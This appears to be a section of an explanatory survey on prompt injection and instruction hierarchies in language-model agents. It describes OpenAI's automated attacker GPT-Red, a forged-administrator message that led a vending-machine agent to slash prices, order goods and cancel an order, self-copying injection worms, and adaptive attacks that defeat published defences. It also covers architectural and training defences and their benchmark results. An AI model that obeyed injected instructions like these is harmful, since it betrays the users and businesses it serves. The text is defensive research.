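The fifth step requires the defender to finish its work, so a defender that resisted every injection by ignoring every email would still lose. The rules checked in the fourth step keep the attacks realistic. GPT-Red may alter one tool output or a few unprotected files, but not a user's file of standing instructions. However, it has more information than most outside attackers would, since it usually sees the user's latest message and often the exact probabilities that the defender gave to each word.

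In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker tended to find a single strong trick and repeat it. Using a group of defenders solved this problem. In another run, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed models. The attacks it found for one model did not always work on the other eight, so it had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses.

They also tested whether training the attacker is worthwhile. Using the IH-Challenge tasks and a smaller GPT-5 model, they compared a self-play attacker with fixed attackers, including one that could test and revise its attempts as in the March recipe. The defender trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust against direct injections held out of training. This supports OpenAI's claim that the attacker and defender drive each other to improve, at least at small scale.

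In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI compares the model with human attackers, using scenarios from a 2025 public competition that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human attackers in 13%.

Skill explains only part of GPT-Red's lead over the humans, because it could also test its attacks on the target repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues also report results for GPT-5.5 without special training as an attacker. It did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test its attacks on the target first. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 when both had this access. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red has not found.

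GPT-Red also attacked a working product, an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent takes orders over Slack, a workplace messaging service, and sets its own prices. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red sent the real agent a message with forged details that made it look as if it came from a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, and to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price. It also cancelled another customer's order.

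After GPT-Red was trained, OpenAI used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and attacks with forged reasoning now work less than 10% of the time. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that attackers cannot use it.

The figure of 0.05% needs some care because the test set a new model against an older attacker. GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. In the experiment with GPT-5-Mini-R, an attacker that trained against the finished model kept getting better at breaking it, and an attacker that trained against GPT-5.6 probably would too. OpenAI sensibly plans to train stronger versions of GPT-Red, but the newest model will always have faced only the attackers that already exist.

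### Injections that copy themselves

The search for new attacks has also turned up more worrying injections, which make an agent carry out a harmful task and also copy the injection into its own output. OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that GPT-Red had found them, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). In the simplest case, an email got the agent to quote the entire message in its reply, which passed the hidden instruction to the next reader. In another case, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools, and its examples show one agent copying an injection but don't show the injection spreading through a chain of agents.

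CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that attacker and victim were both versions of GPT-5.4-mini in the email and file cases, and both GPT-5.5 in a longer attack through Slack messages. OpenAI came across the problem in June while hardening GPT-5.6, and has since made self-copying one of GPT-Red's goals in training. OpenAI expects this to help future models resist such injections better.

The idea behind the attack predates OpenAI's work, although OpenAI described the attack as new. Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* describes Morris II, a program that researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit built on what they called a self-replicating prompt. They tested it on ChatGPT, Gemini and an open model. OpenAI's work adds that an automated attacker can find such injections against much later models.

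Partial protection could be worth more against a worm than against a single theft. Suppose that an infected assistant sends n emails which other assistants read, and that each of those assistants obeys the hidden instruction with probability p. One infection then causes, on average,

R = n × p

new ones. If R is above 1 the worm can keep spreading, and if it is below 1 the outbreak dies out. With 100 emails, training that cut p from 5% to 0.5% would cut R from 5 to 0.5 and stop the spread, although no assistant had become immune. Unfortunately, p depends on the wording, and an attacker will look for the wording with the highest p, which will probably work on most assistants that run the same model.

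### Reasoning about rank, and training on five ranks

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder* (2025), by Zishuo Zheng and colleagues, tries to teach the ranking more directly by training models to work out how a user's request relates to the system message before they answer. It turns an existing set of instructions that can be checked exactly into higher-ranked rules, adds lower-ranked requests that violate them, and uses reinforcement learning to train on these conflicts. Guo and colleagues consider this close to their own method, but say that it includes tasks that are hard for reasons unrelated to rank, uses fixed and weaker attacks, and is more likely to cause over-refusal. They are describing a rival method, but their objection to fixed attacks fits what happened to earlier models.

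Both projects reward only the final answer, so a model scores low if it correctly works out which instruction ranks higher but then breaks the rule anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did this in the tests by Kariyappa and Suh.

Another limitation is that most training uses only three or four ranks. Bolliger and Jäger use five: the platform's policy, the developer's system prompt, settings for an individual user, the user's message, and tool outputs. Five ranks give ten pairs that can conflict. Most of their roughly 8,700 training examples consist of a conflict, a right answer that follows the higher rank, and a wrong answer that follows the lower one.

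They also want serious violations to count for more. Number the ranks from 0 for the platform to 4 for tool outputs, and let i be the rank that should win and j the rank that tries to override it. The loss for one example, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(βΔ − δ), with δ = 0.3 × (j − i) × (4 − i).

Δ measures how far training has raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one. β is a constant, here 0.1, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If δ were always zero, this would be ordinary preference training. A larger δ means the model must favour the right answer more strongly before the loss becomes small. δ is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8 when a tool output conflicts with the platform's policy, 0.3 × 3 × 3 = 2.7 when the invoice email conflicts with the developer's rule about company files, and 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3 when the email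 conflicts only with the clerk's own request. The scheme therefore requires the weakest preference for the right answer when the user is the victim, which is a debatable choice for an office assistant.

Llama-3.1-8B followed the higher rank in 24.5% of conflicts before any training and 83.8% after this training, averaged over the ten pairs. With ordinary preference training, it reached 81.4% but refused about twice as many harmless requests.

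That starting point makes the improvement look larger than it was. The untrained model had never seen the special tokens that marked the five ranks, and it gave an empty reply to about half the prompts. When Bolliger and Jäger removed the tokens and presented the same conflicts as plain text, the untrained model followed the higher rank 66.0% of the time and the trained one 79.3%.

Conflicts between neighbouring ranks were the hardest. The trained model got 71.9% of them right, compared with 97.5% of conflicts between a tool output and the platform's policy. One reason may be that distant ranks are easy to tell apart, since a platform policy is worded very differently from a web page.

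In another experiment that supports this, the researchers merged the top three ranks into one for training and then tested the model on all five, using a simpler formula for δ that ignores how high the victim ranks. The model's average score rose from 71.9% to 77.8%. But it followed the right instruction only 51.1% of the time when the developer's prompt conflicted with a user's settings, which look similar to it. It did well on the other two pairs inside the merged rank, probably because it could recognise platform policy by its style. It had learned much of the ranking without learning to read the labels, the same fault that role probes found in other models.

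These results come from one model with 8 billion parameters and one training run for each variant. GPT-4o judged the answers, the model had no tools, and Bolliger and Jäger tested no adaptive attacks. They advise against using their method as the only defence against a motivated attacker.

### What carries over to new attacks

Training on the hierarchy carries over to new kinds of task. It made GPT-3.5 more resistant to jailbreaks even though the training included none, and simple exercises about PINs and word lists made GPT-5-Mini better at ignoring injected commands. This is good evidence that models learn something more general than a list of forbidden phrases.

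As a harder test, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and everything involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the held-back attacks, depending on the set, and every human-written attack from the 2025 competition. But GPT-Red wrote the held-back attacks as well as the training ones, and the human-written attacks predate GPT-5.6. In the Gray Swan test that Schneier quotes, where outsiders brought new attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5. These results suggest that robustness transfers more easily to new tasks than to new attackers.

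It is also unclear whether the models have learned to read the role tag or to recognise an attack. The GPT-Red paper prints samples of GPT-5.6's written reasoning about injections. One describes tool output as "untrusted", which is the rule the hierarchy is meant to teach, but others describe the text as "malicious" or "weird", which is a judgement about content. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives a model, and training would reward both habits equally, since the attacker's goals are things like stealing data, running unknown code and deleting folders. The two habits would lead to different behaviour on a harmless instruction in the wrong place. Edelman and colleagues used many requests of that kind, and Claude Opus 5 followed fake user messages inside tool outputs about as often as real ones.

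Training on exactly graded tasks also doesn't correct wrong tags from the harness or help the model guess how much authority a user meant to delegate. And the hierarchy ranks only instructions, so it doesn't cover a false statement that contains none. In one of the printed samples, a web page contained an instruction to put a certain bank account into a document the user had requested. GPT-5.1 followed the instruction, while GPT-5.6 recognised and ignored it. If the page had only stated a false account number, there would have been no instruction to ignore.

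## Would a different architecture solve it?

A model trained to follow the hierarchy still receives the role tag as a few tokens at the start of each message, and has to keep track of the role for every later word. Several research groups have instead changed the model so that it also takes a source label for every token, supplied by the harness. The label is separate from the text, so nothing an attacker writes in an email can alter it. This defeats forged markers, provided the harness assigns the labels correctly, but the model still has to learn how to treat text labelled as a stranger's.

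The attention formula shows where a label can enter:

hₜ ← hₜ + Σ aₜₛ W hₛ

Researchers have tried building the label into each of three places: the starting vectors h, the weights a that set how much each earlier position counts, and the contributions W h.

### Marking the starting vectors

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a learned vector for the source to the ordinary vector for the word:

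starting vector = vector for the token + vector for its source

Wu and colleagues use four sources: system, user, data and the model's own output. The word "forward" therefore starts out as a different vector in the clerk's request than in the supplier's email. In Llama-3-8B, whose vectors contain 4,096 numbers, the method adds only 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 parameters, though they also fine-tuned the rest of the model.

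They trained Llama-2-13B on about 50,000 ordinary tasks and then attacked it with instructions to print the word "hacked". With reserved tokens marking the data, four kinds of attack succeeded 49% of the time on average. Adding the source vectors cut this to 34%. The success rate of the most effective attack, which forges a finished answer and then gives a new instruction, fell from 93% to 60%. When the training data also contained attacks, the source vectors reduced the success rate of attacks in unfamiliar positions from 17% to 10%. But without the reserved tokens, the source vectors made almost no difference to a model trained on ordinary tasks.

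The gains shrank when attackers adapted. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o repeatedly revise its attacks against three versions of Llama-3-8B, each trained on different data. The source vectors cut the attacks' success rate from 60% to 43% in one version and from 87% to 65% in another, but only from 35% to 30% in the version trained on hierarchy conflicts. Optimised jailbreaks still succeeded at least 96% of the time. The researchers had not expected the vectors to stop these, since a harmful request from a user is correctly labelled as coming from the user.

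ASIDE rotates the vectors of data tokens instead of adding something to them. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

Suppose the vector for "forward" were (3, 1). It would stay (3, 1) in the clerk's request but become (−1, 3) in the email. These vectors are at right angles, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation preserves lengths and angles among the data tokens, so "invoice" and "bill" stay as close as before, and the model can reuse much of what it learned in training about their meanings. ASIDE adds no parameters. When Zverev and colleagues tried other angles on Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees gave the best separation.

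The researchers fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 51,800 ordinary tasks, none of which contained attacks. Separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than for models that had reserved tokens and an explanatory prompt. On a test with commands hidden in emails, web pages and tables, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. For the "hacked" attacks, it fell from 33% to 10% for Mistral 7B, but only from 43% to 41% for Llama 3.1 8B.

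To check that the rotation was responsible, Zverev and colleagues gave only the injected words their unrotated vectors. The model then obeyed the injection almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation affects behaviour. But the tests used fixed attacks in single exchanges, so they don't show how well ASIDE resists an attacker who adapts.

The same experiments cast doubt on the earlier method. On Llama 2 13B, where Wu and colleagues had reported a fall from 49% to 34%, Zverev and colleagues found 45% without the source vectors and 44% with them. The two groups used similar attacks but slightly different training data, so the benefit may depend on details of the training. Zverev and colleagues also found that the added vectors separated instructions from data perfectly at the first layer, but this advantage largely disappeared in later layers. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction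 Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) proposes remedying this by adding a learned source vector again at every layer.

ASIDE has since failed a harder test. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied it to GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model that uses tools. They tried several ways of adapting it, but the model largely lost the ability to call tools and completed only 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated office benchmark. Three of the researchers had also worked on ASIDE, so they are unlikely to have failed because they didn't know the method.

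### Limiting where untrusted text can go

A second group of designs uses the label to change the attention weights. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, assign every token to one of four "rings": system, assistant, user and untrusted. Before the model turns its attention scores into weights, it adds a number that depends only on the two rings involved:

score = (match between the two tokens) + B(ring of reader, ring of source)

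B is a table of 16 learned numbers, shared by every layer. At the start of the final training stage, the entries for the assistant's or user's tokens attending to untrusted ones are strongly negative, and the rest are zero. An entry of −3, for example, would leave an untrusted token with e⁻³, or about 5%, of its usual weight before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. The design also adds source vectors like those of Wu and colleagues.

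With this design, Llama-3-8B obeyed at most 0.03% of injections on three tests unlike its training data. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, it obeyed 0.3% to 8.6%. Zhang and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks, which had full access to the model's weights and searched for a string that would work on many inputs. These succeeded 1.4% and 1.6% of the time, compared with about 50% on the original model.

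These figures are impressive, but the training examples leave out the hardest part of the task. In each attacked example, only the injected sentence belongs to the untrusted ring, and the surrounding document counts as permitted text. A harness that could label the clerk's email this way would already have found the attack. In practice, the harness would have to mark the whole email as untrusted, and the model would then suppress the invoice along with the hidden command. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate text in that ring just as strongly. Their main test of usefulness doesn't measure this problem, because it consists of general requests with no untrusted document.

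Shilov and colleagues try to keep the email readable by adjusting attention separately in different parts of the model. Each layer performs attention many times in parallel, in units called heads, and some heads seem to specialise in following instructions while others copy or retrieve text. Heads of Security gives each head its own learned gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply its attention to trusted text, untrusted text and formatting tokens. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the clerk's request and the hidden command. With gates of 1 and 0.1, the weights become 0.5 and 0.05, and after rescaling the request gets 91% of the attention and the command 9%. Another head can keep its gate for untrusted text at 1 and attend to the invoice normally.

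The researchers checked whether the separate gates matter by giving every head in GPT-OSS-20B the same fixed reduction. On AgentDojo, the results were:

| Weight given to untrusted text, relative to normal | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 24% in every head | 11.1% | 60.8% |
| 9% in every head | 1.5% | 50.8% |
| 4% in every head | Under 0.4% | 22.6% |
| Learned separately for each head | 1.1% | 59.6% |

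Uniform suppression prevents attacks mainly by making the model unable to use what it reads. The learned gates do much better, so a model can take in much of a document's content without obeying the commands in it.

Heads of Security was also tested against stronger adaptive attacks than the other designs were. Shilov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train attacker models, then tested them on 100 new goals. The best attacker succeeded on 97% of goals against GPT-OSS-20B, 85% after SecAlign training, and 10% with the gates. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%. The attackers trained directly against the gated models were not the most successful, probably because they succeeded too rarely to learn much. A better training method might therefore raise the success rates against the gated models.

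An attacker with access to the model's weights did much better. Shilov and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to improve an attack on the gates over 50 rounds, then optimised a separate string for each test case. More than half of the attacks succeeded. Reaching a 50% success rate took about three times as much computation as without the gates, but this was at most 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, which a single modern AI chip can do in minutes. The gates may deter attackers who can only send messages to a model, but they offer little protection if its weights are public.

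### Steering a finished model

The third place to intervene is in the contributions W h, and this requires no training. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, published their method, V-Steer, in July 2026. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the whole input once and stores the contribution of every token in every head, as it normally would.
2. V-Steer takes the first word the model is about to write and calculates how strongly each conflicting instruction pushes towards that word through each head.
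3. Where the lower-ranked instruction pushes harder, V-Steer multiplies the stored contributions of the higher-ranked instruction by 3.5 and those of the lower-ranked one by 0.25.
4. The model writes its answer from the edited store.

Because the edit happens only once, the model writes almost as fast as before. Changing the attention weights at every step made it 2.4 times slower.

The researchers tested V-Steer using the test by Geng and colleagues, in which the system and the user give contradictory formatting rules. Without V-Steer, three models of 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the system's rule in 4% to 18% of cases, depending on the wording. V-Steer raised this to between 70% and 92%. Adding a sentence telling the model that it must always follow the rule never raised the rate above 32%. For three of the four models compared on a broader benchmark, V-Steer combined with a written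 reminder of the hierarchy matched or beat a retraining method.

V-Steer did not solve the problem of instructions injected through tools. On that part of the benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B scored zero with and without V-Steer, and 11% with the reminder added. The model also scored zero when the tool's instructions did not conflict with anything, so it may have struggled with the format. These were fixed tests, so they give little evidence of how V-Steer would perform against an attacker who knows it is being used.

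V-Steer also requires identifying which words conflict. In the formatting test, text matching can find the two rules. A cruder version instead boosts the whole system message and weakens the whole user message, which reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score on a general knowledge test from 66.1% to 57.6%. With a gentler setting, the score fell by only about two points, but the model then followed the system's rule 61% of the time.

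The method also does not determine whose instructions should take priority. It strengthens whichever text the software selects, so the software still has to select correctly. Zeng and colleagues, for example, used it to make models favour a rule attributed to an intern over one attributed to a chief executive.

### Knowing the source and acting on it rightly

Even with a perfect label showing who wrote a text, a model must still learn how to act on that label. In Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE, a simple probe could distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the first layer, yet the model still obeyed 41% of the "hacked" attacks. Its training contained no attacks, so it did little to teach the model not to obey commands in data. Adding attacks to the training helps, but training cannot cover every situation.

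The label also cannot determine how much influence a text should have, since a summary of the invoice has to depend on what the supplier wrote. A design with a separate encoder (a second network that reads the email and passes on its content) could enforce the kind of separation that the impossibility theorem exempts, but it would still have to pass on the amount, the due date and whatever the supplier claims about them.

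Unforgeable labels would therefore stop an email from passing itself off as the clerk by copying a user marker, but the email could still try to persuade the assistant by claiming that the finance director had approved the payment. The assistant should report this as the supplier's claim, not as fact. Source labels could help by showing whose claim it was. But the training sets in these studies teach models to do ordinary tasks or to ignore injected commands, not to attribute claims or decide which ones need checking.

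An assistant that silently ignores a hidden command protects the files but doesn't warn the clerk that someone is attacking the firm. Shilov and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions. The original model flagged 11% of them, and the version with all its gates active flagged only 3%. Most of the gates reduce attention to untrusted text, but a minority increase it. With only that minority active, the model flagged 28% and still obeyed fewer than 1%.

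Labels also do not solve the problem of delegated authority. Shilov and colleagues say that a strict separation suits only material meant purely as data, not installation instructions that the user wants an agent to follow. The harness could relabel such instructions as trusted for that task, but any attack hidden in them would then be trusted too.

These designs also have a gap in how they label the model's own writing. Heads of Security treats it as trusted, and Zhang and colleagues give it a ring with unrestricted influence on what follows. If an assistant copies a sentence from the email into its notes, the copy loses the stranger's label. An attacker might therefore try to get the model to repeat a command before acting on it. Labelling everything written after reading an email as untrusted would close this gap, but the assistant's own summary would then be untrusted too.

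### Cost, scale and frontier models

Adding labels to an existing open model takes little training. Fine-tuning one model with ASIDE took at most three hours on eight high-end chips. Heads of Security trains only 46,080 parameters in Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 349 million for SecAlign. Training fewer parameters also seems to do less damage. On a hard knowledge test with five worked examples before each question, the original model scored 56%, the Heads of Security version 55% and the SecAlign version 16%. The SecAlign version often failed because it answered one of the examples instead of the question.

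Building labels in from the beginning of training would be much more expensive. Zhang and colleagues think their design would suit this approach but did not have the computing power to try it. Ordinary web text is also not labelled to show which words are instructions and which are data, so a company would have to create the labels or introduce them later in training.

Whether results carry over to larger models depends on the design. Wu and colleagues tested only models of 8 and 13 billion parameters and leave open whether their results hold for larger ones. ASIDE worked on small models in single exchanges but failed on a 20-billion-parameter model that used tools. The learned gates worked on models of both 20 and 70 billion parameters, but on AgentDyn, another benchmark for agents, they reduced the share of tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed when it was not under attack from 34% to 18%.

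The largest models in these studies have 70 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot inspect the architecture of closed models such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's published accounts of its hierarchy describe role tokens and training but do not mention source labels inside the network. Its open gpt-oss models have no such labels, so Shilov and colleagues had to add their own.

Their one comparison with a current commercial model is encouraging. The best of their trained attackers succeeded on 36% of goals against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 10% against the much older GPT-OSS-20B with gates. But the gated model's task was easier, because it could treat every tool output as data.

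## How often do attacks still succeed, and how far can the figures be trusted?

The best attacker that Shilov and colleagues trained reached 36% of its goals against GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. Two other figures from 2026 are for the same model. OpenAI's own attacker got it to follow hidden instructions in 2.94% of attempts, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 43.9% of the time in a benchmark based on public hacking contests. All three figures can be right because the attackers, tasks and counting methods differed.

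The reported success rate can depend heavily on whether testers count attempts or scenarios. Suppose a tester attacks two models, making 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. If the attack on the first model succeeds exactly once in every scenario, only 0.5% of attempts succeed, but the attacker has succeeded in 100% of the scenarios. If the attack on the second model succeeds every time in one scenario and never in the other 39, both figures are 2.5%. The second model therefore looks five times worse than the first by attempts, but 40 times better by scenarios.

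### The newest figures

Developers publish most of these rates in system cards, the test reports that accompany major models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes two tests built from known attacks. In one, the attacks arrive through connectors, which link the model to services such as email. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of these attacks, GPT-5.2 97.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, 100%. The other uses stronger attacks on search and function-calling, and the score rose from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 91.0% for Sol. OpenAI has since retired both tests because recent models score too close to the maximum.

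In August 2026 OpenAI added a harder test, in which GPT-Red writes the attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. These percentages are shares of all attempts in OpenAI's test environments, and TechRepublic notes that they don't measure the probability of a breach in a real product.

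A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. The attacker's success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of about 18. Direct attacks on Astra succeeded 0.01% of the time.

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so outside attackers provide a useful check. Gray Swan runs public contests to write injections that work on leading models. It turned attacks from contests in early 2026 into a benchmark, with help from AI developers and from government AI testing bodies in Britain and the United States. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan removed duplicates and selected 1,804 attacks that transferred well between models. They cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. The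 attackers try to cause irreversible harm, such as deleting data or moving money.

The table below compares the main results. Most of the July figures come from a passage of Anthropic's Opus 5 report that Schneier quotes, and the one for Fable 5 is from The Decoder. The September figures come from the system cards for Astra and Fable 5.1.

| Model | GPT-Red, direct: attempts that succeeded | GPT-Red, indirect: attempts that succeeded | Gray Swan, July: success within 15 attempts | Gray Swan, September: success within 15 attempts |
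|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 3.32% | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 2.94% | 43.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% | – | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | – | 1.0% |
| Muse Spark | – | – | 16.5% | – |
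| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | – | 9.2% |

Robustness mostly rose from one release to the next. Gray Swan's September attacks succeeded less than a third as often against Astra as against Sol, and less than a sixth as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. The exception was Sol, which was almost exactly as robust as GPT-5.5 on this benchmark.

The September figures do not apply to GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, the newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A new release can be more capable without being harder to attack, as the step to Sol shows.

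### Figures that look comparable but are not

The table gives two Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 5, 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September. Between those dates, the benchmark behind Anthropic's figures gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic began running the test with classifiers that send some risky-looking requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Sol's rate also rose, from 20.0% to 27.0%. Comparing Astra's 8.5% with the July figure for Opus 5 would overstate Anthropic's lead, because 8.5% is more than four times the July figure but less than twice the September one.

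Comparing 8.5% with 4.8% is fairer but still inexact. OpenAI's figure is based on 1,810 attacks and Anthropic's on 1,804. OpenAI says it tested Astra with its safeguards enabled, whereas Anthropic left its general classifiers on but switched off its protections against prompt injection, a difference that, if anything, favours Astra.

Contestants also tailor their attacks to the models they are targeting, so a model used in a contest tends to do worse on the resulting benchmark than one that came later. Anthropic therefore leaves out models that were targets in the contests. This makes the comparison among the remaining models fairer, but they all face attacks that people wrote for other models.

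Changing the attacker can even reverse how models rank. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Luna was the most robust against GPT-Red's indirect attacks and Sol the least, but the order was reversed on Gray Swan's benchmark. OpenAI counts single attempts, while these Gray Swan figures allow 15, which may explain part of the reversal. A company choosing among the three could not tell from either test alone which model would be safest in its own product.

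Some figures mainly measure a model other than the one named. Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and at least once in 31 scenarios, compared with 0.3% of attempts and seven scenarios for Claude Sonnet 5. But in 95% of the Fable 5.1 cases, a classifier for cybersecurity risks had passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, which gave the answer. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% is a fair figure for what a user of the product would get in these scenarios, but it is little evidence of how well Fable 5.1 itself resists attack.

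Protective software can distort the figures in the other direction, by making a model seem more resistant than it is. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The perfect result for Opus 5 in the browser also depended on safeguards. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's products scan incoming text for hidden instructions and block dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, the success rate was 3.7% against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Only the rates without safeguards help to answer whether the model itself can keep to a hierarchy, although customers care about the rates with them.

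Success rates also depend on the kind of task. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in Gray Swan's benchmark came when the agent operated a computer through its screen. Attacks on those tasks had a 4.1% success rate within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use. The 1.0% average would therefore understate the risk for a firm that wanted an agent to click through its accounting software.

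### A perfect score on a fixed list

Most of these tests use attacks with harmful goals, so a model can pass by recognising a theft or a deletion. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, tested the ranking more directly. They wrote 2,323 conflicts, some between the system message and the user and others between the user and a tool output, along with 365 control cases without a conflict. They ran each case five times on each of 32 model configurations. A model passed if its response kept to the higher-ranked requirement.

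Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system message in 84.6% of cases where it conflicted with a user, but followed the user's task in only 69.6% of cases where it conflicted with a tool output. A high score on one kind of conflict did not guarantee a high score on the other. Grok 4.20, for example, scored 92.7% against users and 61.2% against tool outputs.

The models were better at refusing dangerous actions than at ignoring instructions that looked harmless. When text in a tool output told them to disclose details of another customer's support ticket, they resisted 86.8% of the time on average. They resisted only 49.8% of the time when the text told them to change the format or language of their answer, and 45.4% when it told them to misreport what the tool had returned. An assistant like this would probably keep the clerk's files inside the firm,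 but it might still give the clerk a false summary of the invoice if the email told it to.

Warnings in the system message helped some models a great deal. A detailed warning about tool outputs raised Grok 4.20's pass rate on tool conflicts from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5% with or without it. The average score across all 32 configurations rose from 63.4% with no warning to 76.2% with the detailed one.

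Claude Opus 4.6 passed every one of the benchmark's 1,824 tool conflicts in all five runs, but it was still vulnerable to hidden instructions in other tests. When it operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate still reached 57.1%. The attacker's persistence explains only part of the difference from the benchmark, because the tasks were different too. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

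The injections in McCauley and colleagues' benchmark come in four fixed formats, including a plain sentence added to the tool output and a request to pause the task and do something else. Like any static test, the benchmark measures average performance against known attacks, but an attacker needs only one attack that works, and it may be new. Static tests are still useful for finding weaknesses, since a model that fails known attacks is certainly insecure. Passing is much weaker evidence of security, especially if the developer has trained the model on similar examples.

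### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of how badly static tests can mislead. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

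In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed texts, tried them on the defended system, and wrote better ones based on those that came closest to working. Nasr and colleagues did this in four ways. One method used the model's internal gradients to choose tokens, and another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack. A third was a genetic algorithm, in which a language model repeatedly altered the most promising texts. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to succeed.

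| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text with delimiters | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% (jailbreaks) |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against harmful requests | 100% (jailbreaks) |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
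| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors look for attacks | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector looks for attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model again on a harmless task and compares its actions | 95% |

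Static attacks had produced very different results, succeeding as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a later version of the SecAlign training method.

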